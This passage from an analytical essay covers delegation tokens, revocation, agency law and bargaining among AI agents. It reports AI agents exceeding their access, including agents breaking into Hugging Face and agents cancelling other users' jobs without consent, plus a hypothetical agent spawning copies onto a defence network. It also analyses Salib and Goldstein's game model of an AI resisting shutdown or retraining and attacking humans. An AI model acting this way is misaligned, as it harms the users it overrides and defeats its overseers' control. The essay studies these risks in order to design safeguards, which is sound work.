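1. **Grant.** Once A has paid, the operator writes the terms as a text g and computes a code c₀ = F(k, g), where k is a secret key. Nobody can compute F without its first input or work that input out from the result. A's agent receives g and c₀. If it changes 500 to 5,000, the code no longer matches.
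2. **Delegation.** A's agent passes some of the work to a helper. It adds a restriction r, "at most 200 queries a minute, until 14:30", and computes c₁ = F(c₀, r). The helper receives g, r and c₁. It can add further restrictions in the same way, but to remove r it would need c₀.
3. **Use.** At 14:10 the helper sends a query with its token. The operator's program recomputes both codes from k, confirms that they match, checks the time and the rate, and runs the query.
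4. **Refusal.** At 14:31 the helper sends another query. Its code is still genuine, but its time has run out, so the program refuses.

If A's principal had dismissed the helper at 14:20, the operator could have put c₁ on a list of cancelled codes. The program recomputes every code in the chain, so cancelling c₁ would also have stopped anyone the helper had passed its permission to. Revocation cannot undo queries that have already run, and it may take time to reach every server, which is a reason to issue tokens that expire quickly.

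The power to revoke also creates a risk for A. Under the written-out entry, neither B nor the operator may cancel a consent after A has paid, but the operator holds the key and the list, so it could cancel the token anyway. The token protects B against A's agent, but A has to rely on a contract and the courts for protection against the operator.

### Copying an agent copies its tokens

If A's principal starts nine copies of its agent, all ten agents have the same token. They share its limit of 500 queries a minute if the operator keeps one count for the token, but they can send 5,000 a minute if ten servers each keep their own count. Similarly, the seller has to mark a token for a single purchase as used before another copy can present it.

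Revoking the shared token stops all ten agents, including any that have done nothing wrong. To stop them individually, A's principal has to give each agent its own restricted token from the start, perhaps for 50 queries a minute. But then an idle agent's share goes unused.

A copy that runs on someone else's machine is more worrying because it may also have the agent's token. To prevent the copy from using the token, the operator can require a second secret, kept in a device that the original agent can use but cannot read. The digital certificates in Arbel and colleagues' proposal for AI-run companies would need a similar precaution, because someone could copy the AI manager that holds them.

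### Software architecture and agency law

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that ordinary software architecture can discipline AI agents in ways "arguably stronger than" the law's methods for human agents. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, relies heavily on penalties. A person who exceeds their authority may lose their pay or become personally liable for the deal. Financial loss and prison do not deter software as they do a person. But software usually has to send a request to another program to affect anything outside itself. It sends the request in a fixed format through an application programming interface (API), and the other program can refuse it.

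In one example, a historian named Marla asks an agent to acquire any references to an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent tries to buy a rare book listed at $24 million because two sellers' pricing programs have been reacting to each other. (A book about flies reached that price on Amazon in 2011.) The seller's system submits the charge to Marla's card company, which declines it because the price exceeds her credit limit. The limit stops the purchase without anyone having to foresee this mistake or train the agent to avoid it.

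The example is plausible, but the mistake is easy to catch because it is so large. If the book had cost $4,000 and Marla's limit were $5,000, the purchase would have gone through. Desai and Riedl mention alerts for large payments and the right to dispute a charge afterwards, but both depend on Marla noticing. A credit limit would also have stopped a human assistant, so the advantage comes from the check itself, though AI agents may have to pass such checks more often than people do.

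Desai and Riedl acknowledge that an agent with access to a computer's terminal can run any command a person could type there. A designer can therefore no longer contain it by limiting which APIs it knows about. A token protects a resource only if every route to that resource passes through the token check. In July 2026, OpenAI agents crossed access boundaries when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for the evaluator METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

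Even a perfect check controls only access. A's agent can send its permitted 100 queries during B's busiest minutes to put pressure on B. An agent permitted to read B's customer records can pass them to a competitor, and the operator's program will detect only a permitted read. The agent can also run queries for another agent that has no token. The operator can narrow the permission, for example by releasing totals instead of individual records, but some harmful uses look exactly like legitimate ones when they happen. The operator needs a way to impose consequences for these afterwards.

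### Deposits, logs and courts

The operator could hold a deposit from A's principal in escrow. Like the charges for excess batches, the deposit has to be large enough to make up for undetected breaches. If A could sell B's records for 40 and the operator would detect the sale half the time, the deposit has to exceed 80. The operator can collect it without tracing A or winning a lawsuit. But a deposit large enough to deter A may not cover B's loss, and poorer principals may not be able to afford it. The operator should not keep forfeited deposits, because it would then profit from finding breaches.

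Deciding whether a breach occurred requires a log of which token each agent used, when, and for what. If each token carries the chain of delegation, the log also shows how the helper got its authority from A's principal. The agents should not be able to edit this log, and the operator should not be able to edit it unnoticed. One way to make edits detectable is to give each entry a short digest computed from its contents and the previous digest, and to send B the latest digest every day. Any later change to an old entry would then produce a mismatch.

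Arbel and colleagues open their paper with a story set in 2030 that shows what can happen without records tying agents to people. A homeowner lets an agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the one that approved the connection gave a name and build number that nobody will claim. The networks accepted default passwords, which don't identify anyone. If they had required a token tied to a principal, investigators could have followed the chain of agents back to a person. Arbel and colleagues call this kind of link thin identity.

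Under agency law, as Desai and Riedl explain, someone who makes a deal without disclosing their principal is personally bound by it, so the other side can rely on them to perform. An AI agent with no assets can't provide that assurance. A seller should therefore refuse requests without a verified principal. Many online services already have reason to do this because they need to trace fraud and abuse.

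When a company is identifiable, courts may hold it responsible for its software. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, and the airline then refused to give it. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this. Desai and Riedl cite the case as a warning against legal personhood for software, which companies could use to avoid liability.

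The tribunal knew whom to hold responsible, and the airline could pay. Courts can order damages or an injunction, but agent A may do a great deal of harm before they act. By then, A's principal may be bankrupt, or may have had no practical way to control A. In those cases, whether B keeps what it is entitled to depends on how A itself behaves.

### Learning to respect property

Most developers train their language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Desai and Riedl consider this a strong barrier to rogue agents. The training makes harmful responses less likely but does not rule them out, and a determined user can sometimes get around it.

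People can also learn to respect property by dealing with one another. *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* (Kimbrough, 2010) studied a small laboratory economy where participants could specialise, trade, and freely take one another's goods. Kimbrough first built software agents that treated others as others treated them and improved their strategies in small steps. These agents behaved like people when the rules protected property, so Kimbrough used them to predict what people would do when the rules did not.

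The predictions failed. In five of six sessions, people invented a convention of "mutual taking", in which each side took goods from the other, and this exchange replaced theft. The software agents had not invented the convention, but when Kimbrough made it available to them, they adopted it and again behaved like people.

Participants in these sessions respected property without outside enforcement, but only when someone found a workable convention. Language-model agents might find one more easily than Kimbrough's simple programs, since they can talk and have learned from human writing. A designer could also supply the convention, for example by giving agents a standard way to offer and accept swaps.

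*Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, 2010) describes an experiment with no outside enforcement, in which property emerged in only some groups. The successful groups understood the gains from trade, persuaded their members that everyone would benefit from avoiding theft, and showed their commitment through their actions. Giving participants private means of protecting their goods made results worse on average.

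In the experiment *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, a history of unenforced property rights made it harder for people to develop the relationships that specialisation and trade required. An operator who plans to rely on conventions later may therefore do better to enforce entitlements strictly at first. Another reason to write entitlements down is that formal property rights can make people respect strangers' property, apart from any effect of enforcement (Fabbri et al., 2024).

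All of this evidence about conventions comes from people or from simple programs designed to imitate them. Kimbrough's participants also stood to gain from each other's continued cooperation, but an AI system that could take everything at once might not.

### The conflict in "AI Rights for Human Safety"

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider AI systems that have goals humans do not share, can reason strategically, and are powerful enough to have some chance of resisting human control. Under current law, such a system is its developer's property. The developer has reason to shut it down or retrain it, because a more obedient system could make better use of the same computing power. The system has reason to resist, and it can expect police and governments to side with the developer.

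Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs, each treated as one player. A human attack includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attack is anything that would permanently stop humans from pursuing their own goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

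This is another Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whether the other side attacks (1,000 instead of 0) or not (5,000 instead of 3,000), so both attack. The numbers are invented, but their order follows from Salib and Goldstein's stated assumptions: a successful attacker gains the other side's resources, attacks destroy value, attacking is better than being attacked, and mutual attacks destroy the most. Threatening to punish the AI does not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

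A right not to be deleted may not stop an AI from attacking. Salib and Goldstein represent the right as a transfer from humans to an AI that obeys them. In their example, the AI receives 1,500 and humans keep 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by attacking, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. If a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999 instead of 5,000, however, humans would still have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, leaving them with 2,999 at most. They would then rather leave the AI alone, and it would attack. Humans also lose whatever the right gives the AI, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will keep honouring it.

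### Why small trades might keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them, all of which corporations can already do. With these rights, an AI could design a vaccine in return for computing power, then use the computing power for its own goals. It needs property rights so that its owner cannot confiscate what it earns, and the right to sue so that people cannot extract better terms by threatening to destroy it.

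The two sides could not rely on a peace treaty, because nobody would be left to enforce it if one side destroyed the other or took over the courts. Courts can enforce a contract for a vaccine, though, and the parties can then make another contract. In the model, a successful surprise attack gains the attacker 5,000, but attacking ends all further trade. Each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, which is more than it would have gained by attacking.

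Trade does not remove the danger completely. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking (a payoff of 1,000) than by being caught unprepared (0). Salib and Goldstein argue that legal rights would also help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

They also leave out the discounting of later gains and write that it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. This understates the problem. If each trade is worth δ times as much as the one before it, with δ less than 1, endless trading is worth

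3 / (1 − δ).

This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is greater than 0.9994. With one trade a day, the condition fails if the parties discount the future by more than about 20% a year, including any discount for the chance that the other side attacks. The condition would be much easier to satisfy with thousands of trades a day, so the argument depends on how much AI systems and people have to offer each other.

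Salib and Goldstein support the link between trade and peace with evidence about people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomized trial, Israelis who received the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make that link more credible, but none of the groups studied could copy itself or do all of the other side's work.

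### Whether a much stronger party would trade

Salib and Goldstein argue from comparative advantage that an AI could have reason to deal with humans even if it did everything better than they do. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare a tax return in half an hour, but would lose $500 in fees. An accountant takes an hour and charges $300, so the lawyer hires the accountant despite being faster.

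An AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers to free its chips for more valuable work. The trade would continue even if the AI became more capable, because it would then lose more by spending chips on routine work. Salib and Goldstein concede that the argument fails if the AI is short of something that people need to live. If energy were scarce, for example, the AI would do better to take the energy people need and maintain the servers itself.

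Comparative advantage shows that trade can be better than no trade, but not that it is better than seizing the other party's property. A lawyer who benefits from an accountant's work has no realistic way to seize the accountant's house, but a sufficiently powerful AI could compare the value of people's work with what it could do with their land, power stations and factories. Suppose the AI's discount factor, δ, is 0.9999 and each trade is worth 3, so that trading forever is worth 30,000. If the value of each trade falls to 0.3, the total falls to 3,000, and the AI would gain more from an attack worth 5,000.

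Salib and Goldstein also rely on the burdens and risks of war to deter the AI. The AI would need weapons, might lose, and might win only after people had destroyed much of what it wanted. They argue that only an extremely powerful AI could ignore these problems. But by their own reasoning, an AI would attack once it expected to gain more than it would lose from the fighting and the end of trade, which could happen long before it was powerful enough to ignore them.

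### Accumulated wealth

The rights that let an AI trade also let it become rich, and it could use the money to buy weapons, political influence or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein answer that even an AI that could win a war would have reason to keep the peace if peace were worth more to it than winning. In their example, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that.

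By the same arithmetic, an AI that grows wealthier can get better terms of peace because it is more likely to win a war. If its chance of winning rises to 90%, it can expect 72% of all resources from war, and humans can expect 8%. If the two sides evenly split the 20% they save by not fighting, the AI gets 82% and humans get 18%. Both still do better under peace than war, but the disagreement point, which is what each side expects if they fail to agree, is now much worse for humans.

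Humans who saw this coming might attack while their chances were still even. They would expect 40% of current resources from an early war and 18% of future resources from a later peace, so waiting would leave them better off only if total resources grew by a factor of more than about 2.2. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to create enormous wealth, which would favour waiting, but humans would have to trust the AI to leave them their share.

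Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, so that an AI could lose its legal protection if it used its resources to become more able to harm people. They would also deny AI systems the rights to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight, and keep all their activities private. They argue that fines and confiscation can deter an AI that owns property, because it has something to lose. They conclude that AI rights, where they make any difference, are much more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. Their model describes conditions under which that would be true, but its payoffs are assumptions, so it cannot show how likely those conditions are.

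Desai and Riedl's objection to legal personhood also applies here, because a developer might transfer risky work to an AI with its own legal identity and few assets, then leave victims to sue the AI. Legislators could avoid this by keeping developers liable as well. AXRP's *44* (2025), a podcast interview with Salib, discusses whether companies could profitably make AI systems with rights. If the AI keeps everything it earns, nobody has much reason to pay for its training. If it owes most of its earnings to its developer, it gains less from each trade, so peace is worth less to it.

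Enforcing the proposed duties also requires someone to see what an AI buys, limit how much computing power it can obtain, and be able to confiscate its property. Tokens, logs and courts could do this while the AI is still weak enough for them to work. But an AI powerful enough to take over the courts cannot credibly promise to obey them, much as rulers cannot easily bind themselves.

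## Harms that bargaining does not settle

Contracts between agents hold because something more powerful than the agents enforces them. Nothing can enforce a contract against a party that nobody can overrule, so the designer may have to limit that party's power directly. Outcome constraints can also be worth keeping when agreements keep breaking down, when they harm people who took no part in them, or when no payment could make up for the harm.

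### Rulers who cannot bind themselves

People with power and people without it often fail to agree on efficient policies and share the gain, as they would if Coase's reasoning carried over to politics. Krier takes up the economist Daron Acemoglu's explanation that no outside body enforces a contract with the sovereign, so the sovereign can always go back on its word.

Suppose a country produces 100 and its ruler takes 40. If the citizens invested 30, output would rise to 160. The ruler promises to take only 50 afterwards, which would leave the citizens with 160 − 30 − 50 = 80 instead of 60. But once they have invested, the ruler can take 90 and leave them with 40. The citizens expect this, so they don't invest. Buying the ruler out fails for a similar reason. If the ruler steps down in return for a pension, the citizens then hold the power and can stop paying.

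*The Political Coase Theorem* tested the idea in a laboratory and found that groups did better when players had more ways to commit themselves. This held even when only some players could commit, and when committing meant giving up political power.

Krier hopes agents would make it easier to hold rulers to their promises. Public records of who owns what would make expropriation more embarrassing, and software could audit officials continuously. This could work well against a government that fears voters or judges, but it would do much less to restrain a ruler who controls the auditors.

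The database operator has a mild form of the problem, since it could rewrite B's veto at any time, but it is subject to courts and its customers can leave. The problem is far worse for a state or an AI system with no authority above it. Many separate sales of computing power could each benefit both buyer and seller, yet together give the buyer enough power to ignore every contract it has signed. A limit on how much any one party may control has to apply before that happens, even when the seller is happy to sell.

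### Three parties and no stable agreement

Even with reliable courts, a group may be unable to settle on a deal. In 1981 the economists Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen described a case in which two factories are free to pollute, their smoke harms a laundry, and bargaining costs nothing.

| Who cooperates | Profit |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Factory 1: $3,000; Factory 2: $8,000; laundry: $24,000 |
| The two factories | $15,000 between them |
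| Factory 1 and the laundry | $31,000 between them |
| Factory 2 and the laundry | $36,000 between them |
| All three, with both factories closed | $40,000 between them |

The best plan is for the laundry to pay both factories to close. But for the plan to be stable, every pair of firms must receive at least what it could earn by leaving. The three pairs' requirements add up to $15,000 + $31,000 + $36,000 = $82,000. This counts each firm twice, so the three firms together need $41,000 but have only $40,000. The core, which is the set of divisions that no group can improve on by leaving, is therefore empty.

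Suppose the firms agree on $4,750 for Factory 1, $9,750 for Factory 2 and $25,500 for the laundry. Factory 2 and the laundry then have $35,250 between them but could earn $36,000 without Factory 1, so they leave the agreement. Factory 1, left with $3,000, draws the laundry away with a better offer. Factory 2, now alone, makes a deal with Factory 1. The laundry can then win back either factory, and the cycle continues without end.

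In *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, Coase (1981) accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion. He followed the changing deals for six rounds, with each new pair splitting its gain equally, and found that the firms' average profits settled at about $4,333, $9,333 and $25,333. All three would have done better by keeping the original agreement. He added that real contracts last for a set period and include penalties. If a factory had to pay $10,000 for reopening, and the laundry had to pay $20,000 to any firm it abandoned, no firm would gain by leaving.

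Penalties protect an agreement once all three firms have signed it, but they help less before then, because Factory 2 and the laundry can still prefer to sign a contract with each other, and Factory 1 can still outbid one of them. The operator of a database could prevent this by refusing to register a deal between two agents unless the third also signs. Each firm would then compare the three-way deal only with working alone, and the deal gives them $5,000 more to share. But the rule also gives each agent a veto, which it can use to hold out for more.

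Changing who holds the entitlement can also make a stable agreement possible. If the laundry had the right to clean air, it could close both factories and earn $40,000 without paying anyone, and no group could improve on that. So whether a stable agreement exists can depend on who holds the entitlement, contrary to the theorem's claim that the result is the same whoever holds it.

An empty core is a weak reason for a ban in this example. While the firms keep switching partners, they still earn $39,000, only $1,000 less than under the best plan. Closing the factories by mistake could easily cost more than $1,000. But agents that can rewrite contracts in milliseconds might switch so often that switching becomes expensive, so the operator should set a minimum duration for deals.

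### Firms that would all gain from restraint

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that bargaining would also fail to stop firms from automating too much. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the wages it saves, but the worker then spends less, and every firm in the sector shares that loss.

In their illustrative example, the wage is 100 and AI does the same job for 30, saving the firm 70. Workers spend half their income in the sector and recover 30% of what they lose when laid off, so each layoff reduces spending there by 100 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 35. With seven firms, the one that lays off the worker bears only 5 of this loss. Each further job is harder to automate, and the extra cost rises evenly from 0 to 100 for the last one. A firm acting alone therefore automates until the extra cost reaches 70 − 5 = 65, at 65% of its jobs. If the firms maximized their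 joint profit, they would stop when it reached 70 − 35 = 35, at 35% of jobs.

| What the firms do | Profit from automating, per original job |
|---|---|
| All automate 35% | 6.1 each |
| One automates 65%, the rest 35% | 10.6 for that firm, 4.6 for each of the rest |
| All automate 65% | 1.6 each |

Each firm profits most by automating 65% of its jobs, whatever the others do, so a promise to stop at 35% changes nothing unless someone enforces it. Partial agreements don't solve the problem either. If six of the seven firms formed a coalition, they would automate 40% of their jobs to maximize their combined profit. The seventh would earn 9.1 by staying out, compared with 6.1 if it joined and all seven stopped at 35%.

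Agents that bargain for workers would help only a little. By winning severance pay, they would make layoffs more expensive and let laid-off workers keep spending. But most of the damage falls on the owners of rival firms, who take no part in talks between a firm and its workers.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that the obstacle is incentives, "not transaction costs". This is true only if transaction costs exclude the cost of enforcement, which Coase included. Suppose a contract bound all seven firms, but only if all seven signed. Each would then compare 6.1 with 1.6 and sign. The paper rules out such a contract by assuming that rivals cannot observe how much of its work a firm has automated. It adds that there are many firms and that automation is hard to undo, so punishing a firm that cheated would not repair the damage.

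Those obstacles are plausible, and they are a reason to prefer a public authority that can demand payroll and purchasing records. A tax of 30 per automated job would make each firm bear the full 35 and stop at 35%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that only such a tax closes the gap completely.

The size of the gap depends on the model's assumptions. The basic version has identical firms in one sector, fixed wages, AI that produces exactly what a worker would, and owners who spend none of their profits in the sector. Later versions relax several of these assumptions, and the gap usually remains. But it would disappear if laid-off workers quickly found equally well-paid jobs, and if the new jobs paid better, firms would automate too little. Because the model is theoretical, it cannot show which case applies, but it does show that an entitlement is of little use when the other parties cannot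 tell whether anyone has breached it.

### People outside the deal

Bargains reflect only the interests of the people represented in them. Suppose A's batch also delays a charity that uses the database but has no veto, and the charity loses 60. A and B still gain 50 together from their deal, so they make it, even though counting the charity's loss brings the total to 80 − 30 − 60 = −10.

Krier suggests that agents could make it possible to bargain with everyone a decision affects, even when that is thousands of people. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition and name a joint price. A billionaire who wanted to close a public beach for a party would have to make an open offer to everyone who would lose access.

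This would help people who usually lose out because organizing is too much trouble. But someone still has to decide who is affected, and the billionaire is a poor choice. Some people cannot take part, including those not yet born and those who will learn of the harm only years later. A trustee could bargain for them, but nobody could ask them whether the price was right.

Sometimes the purpose of the deal is to harm outsiders. Suppose two agents sell a service that costs 40 to provide, and four customers value it at 100, 80, 60 and 50. If the sellers compete, the price falls to about 40, everyone buys, and the customers gain 130. If the sellers agree to charge 80, only two customers buy. The sellers gain 80, but the customers lose 110. Binding contracts and side payments, which help A and B share the gains from a batch, also help sellers share the profits of a cartel.

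The operator can refuse to enforce promises to keep prices up, which makes each seller's freedom to undercut the other inalienable. This doesn't stop agents that collude without a contract. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to collude spontaneously, and *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes tacit collusion between energy-trading agents among its scenarios for an electricity grid. That scenario is imagined, so it shows how the harm could arise but not how likely it is. Where there is no agreement to cancel, the operator has to watch the results and respond to them, for example by investigating or capping prices that stay far above cost.

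### One agent for each user, or one for everyone

Giving everyone an agent does not guarantee a good result either. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams of agents, one per user, with a single coordinator that serves all the users. It uses up to five recent models and 77 scenarios in four settings. In one setting, four to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of AI tokens that is too small for all their jobs. In a typical case, four researchers wanted 288 million tokens but had only 100 million to share.

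The results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings were as follows. The agents in these teams could send each other messages.

| Setting | Measure | Coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Software changes awaiting release | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

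In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Agents often placed the order before reading a message another agent had already sent.

As token-budget teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. The GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A rule protecting each job would have prevented the interference, but it might also have lowered the total score unless agents could pay each other to let their jobs be cancelled or shrunk.

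In Paliskara and colleagues' token-budget setting, the researchers drew on a common pool and had no individual quotas to sell. The study is therefore good evidence that representation and conversation are not enough, but it provides little evidence of how agents would perform with clear entitlements and enforceable payments. It also does not test what happens to people without agents.

Simple rules closed much of the gap between the teams and the coordinator. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator. In the clinic, instructions such as booking an urgent patient before ending the call raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95%, higher than the coordinator's rate without those instructions.

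A coordinator is the software version of Coase's firm, where a manager's decision replaces bargaining. It works well when users describe their needs honestly, as they did in these scenarios. Users who knew the coordinator favoured urgent jobs would have reason to call all their jobs urgent, and the operator would again need prices or some other check.

### Selling a private choice

Some deals hurt no outsider and still seem objectionable. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that even a very small amount of individual liberty can conflict with the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one state of affairs to another, the preferred state is better for society. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) describes this principle as a normal assumption in economics.

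Sen's example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and two people known as Prude and Lewd. Econlib sets out their preferences:

- **Prude** would most like nobody to read the book. Failing that, Prude would rather read it than let Lewd read it.
- **Lewd** would most like Prude to read it. Failing that, Lewd would rather read it than have it go unread.

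If people may decide what they themselves read, "nobody reads" should beat "Prude reads", because Prude prefers not to read. "Lewd reads" should beat "nobody reads", because Lewd prefers to read. But both people prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto principle "Prude reads" should beat "Lewd reads". Each option loses to another, so society has no best choice.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied in 1974 that people can waive their rights. In his scheme, a person waives a right when using it would lead, through other people's rights or unanimous preferences, to an outcome the person likes no better than the result of waiving it. If Prude refuses to read the book, Lewd will read it, which Prude would like even less than being the one to read it. Prude therefore waives the right to refuse and reads the book. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes the philosopher G.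 A. Cohen's version, in which the two agree that Prude will read it.

Gibbard's solution infers Prude's waiver from Prude's preferences without asking, but someone can prefer the result of waiving a right and still refuse to waive it. An actual contract would avoid this objection, but someone would have to check what Prude and Lewd read at home, because after signing, Prude would still rather leave the book unread and Lewd would still rather read it. Without the contract, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't. Both would prefer the reverse, but if rights are understood as permitted moves, nobody's right has been breached.

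Personal agents could make such contracts common. Krier imagines a health insurer that offers a lower premium to customers who let their agents discourage them from buying sugary food. The insurer wants to save money and has no interest in anyone's morals, but it is still buying influence over a private choice. The designer should require the user's explicit consent, even if the agent knows the user well enough to predict that they would accept, and let the user withdraw it later.

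Even when people explicitly consent to monitoring, their combined choices may harm those who refuse. Suppose half the insurer's customers cost it 80 a year, half cost 120, and everyone pays 100. The insurer offers a price of 85 to customers who accept monitoring, and nearly all the low-cost customers accept. The average cost of the remaining customers rises to almost 120, and so does their premium. A healthy customer who refuses monitoring for the sake of privacy now pays about 20 more because others accepted it.

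*Coercion contract and the limits of the market* (2007) looks for general rules on when the law may forbid voluntary contracts without abandoning the Pareto principle. It points out that economists rely on the word "voluntary" without settling what counts as coercion. The insurance case is hard to classify because every customer is free to refuse, but refusing gets more expensive as others accept. A ban on selling this kind of consent would protect customers who value privacy, but those who would gladly have taken the discount would lose it.

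### Harms that nobody could pay for

Krier excludes catastrophic acts, such as releasing a pathogen, from bargaining, and the state would prohibit them outright. In his scheme, an agent follows the law first, then its provider's terms, then its user's instructions, so no user or provider could authorize it to obtain materials for a biological weapon.

This exception makes economic sense. Suppose an experiment is worth 50 to A's principal and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm of 1,000,000. The expected harm is 100, twice the benefit, so the experiment should not go ahead. But a principal that owns only 1,000 can pay at most that much, so its expected payment is 0.1 and compensation does not deter it. The operator could demand a deposit of 1,000,000, but few principals could afford one, and no deposit would cover the loss of a civilization.

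Requiring consent works no better. If the harm could reach everyone, everyone would have to agree, and a single refusal would block the experiment. Reversing the entitlement would be worse. If people had to pay anyone who could release a pathogen not to do so, others would have reason to acquire the same ability and demand payment.

The prohibition also has to take effect before the harm occurs. "Do not cause a pandemic" is an outcome constraint that nobody can usefully enforce once a pandemic has begun. The designer has to turn it into limits on earlier steps, such as a ban on filling orders for dangerous materials, and those limits will block some harmless research.

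### Choosing among a tradable right, a cap and a prohibition

Most harms are far less extreme than a pandemic. A saleable veto blocks these by default, as a flat ban does, but lets agents make deals to allow them. The veto is better than the ban whenever the gains from the deals that go ahead exceed the combined total of the harm they do to others, the losses from deals the agents should have refused, and the cost of running the system.

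Suppose agents ask to run 100 batches a month and reach deals on 32 of them, with an average gain of 50 per batch, or 1,600 in total. If each batch does 20 of harm to people outside the deal, the total harm is 640 and the tradable right is worth having. If each does 60 of harm, the total is 1,920 and a ban is better. A fee of 60 per batch would be better than either, because it would let through only the batches with gains above 60, but the operator would have to know the harm per batch and be able to collect the fee.

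A cap with tradable permits suits harm that grows quickly once the total passes some level. Suppose the first ten batches harm nobody else, and each one after that does 120 of harm. With no cap, the 22 extra batches do 2,640 of harm, for a net loss of 1,040. If there are ten permits and they go to the most valuable batches, the gain is at least 500.

| Rule | Where it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
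| Tradable right | The agents can identify the few people affected, money can make up for their losses, and both sides can see whether anyone breaks the deal | A's batch delays only B |
| Cap with trade beneath it | The harm depends on the total and falls on many people, or on people without agents, and going slightly over the limit would not be disastrous | A daily limit on batches from all users |
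| Flat prohibition | One act could cause harm that nobody could repair or pay for, or could put a party beyond enforcement, or the act is almost never worth its cost | Deleting the only copy of other users' records |

One resource can need all three. The operator might let A buy B's consent to a batch, limit the number of batches per day, and forbid any agent from deleting the audit log, whatever it offers to pay.

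When the operator cannot tell which rule fits, it should give the most weight to harm it could not undo. If a ban proves too strict, the operator loses some worthwhile batches until it relaxes the rule, but a tradable right that proves too loose may lead to permanent harm, and the operator may also have to take back entitlements that principals have paid for. The operator therefore has reason to start by banning acts whose worst effects are unknown and permanent, and to set a date for reviewing the ban. For ordinary delays, where a mistake wastes an afternoon, the operator can let the agents trade from the start and learn from what they do.

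## Measuring whether the entitlements do the work

Suppose the operator's agents pass their acceptance checks and start trading. The valuable batches run, the wasteful ones don't, and nobody complains. The operator still can't tell whether the entitlements produced this result, because considerate agents might have run the same batches without entitlements.

Suppose half of A's batches are worth 80 and half are worth 20. The delay still costs B's principal 50, or 30 if B has a cache. The best average total is 25 per batch, which requires running only the valuable batches, each adding 50 when B has a cache. Without entitlements, a considerate agent would warn B before each valuable batch and drop the rest. A self-interested agent would run everything without warning, so B would have no cache and the average would be (30 − 30) / 2 = 0.

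| Agents | Average total with entitlements and perfect bargaining | Average total without entitlements |
|---|---|---|
| Considerate | 25 | 25 |
| Self-interested | 25 | 0 |

An operator who tested only considerate agents would conclude that the entitlements have no effect, and one who never removed the entitlements would get 25 every time and might attribute that result entirely to them. The operator therefore has to remove the entitlements, swap their holder, and change the agents while keeping the rules. Each test should change only one of these and keep the tasks and budgets the same.

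### Removing ownership from an artificial economy

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, ran an early removal test on an economy of small computer programs. The programs face a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. One stack is a model that they may not touch, and the other three hold the same blocks, jumbled. The programs have to copy the model by moving one block at a time, then declare that they have finished. They earn a reward only if the whole copy is right, so it is hard to tell which moves deserve credit.

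The economy, called Hayek, has three rules:

- **Everything is owned.** One program at a time owns the whole puzzle. Only the owner may move blocks, sell the puzzle or collect the reward.
- **Trades are voluntary.** The highest bidder buys the puzzle from the current owner. An owner who prefers to keep it can outbid the others at no cost, because it pays itself.
- **Money is conserved.** Whatever one program pays in a trade, another receives.

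A program that buys the puzzle for 40, places some blocks correctly and sells it for 42 makes a profit of 2. Programs that lose too much money disappear, and rich ones produce mutated copies of themselves.

In the best run, hundreds of programs acting in turn solved almost 90% of puzzles with stacks 200 blocks high. That run used a hand-written function that counted correct blocks. Without it, the economy could handle stacks of about 50. Genetic programming, which breeds programs without having them trade, solved at most 70% of three-block puzzles and 30% of four-block ones.

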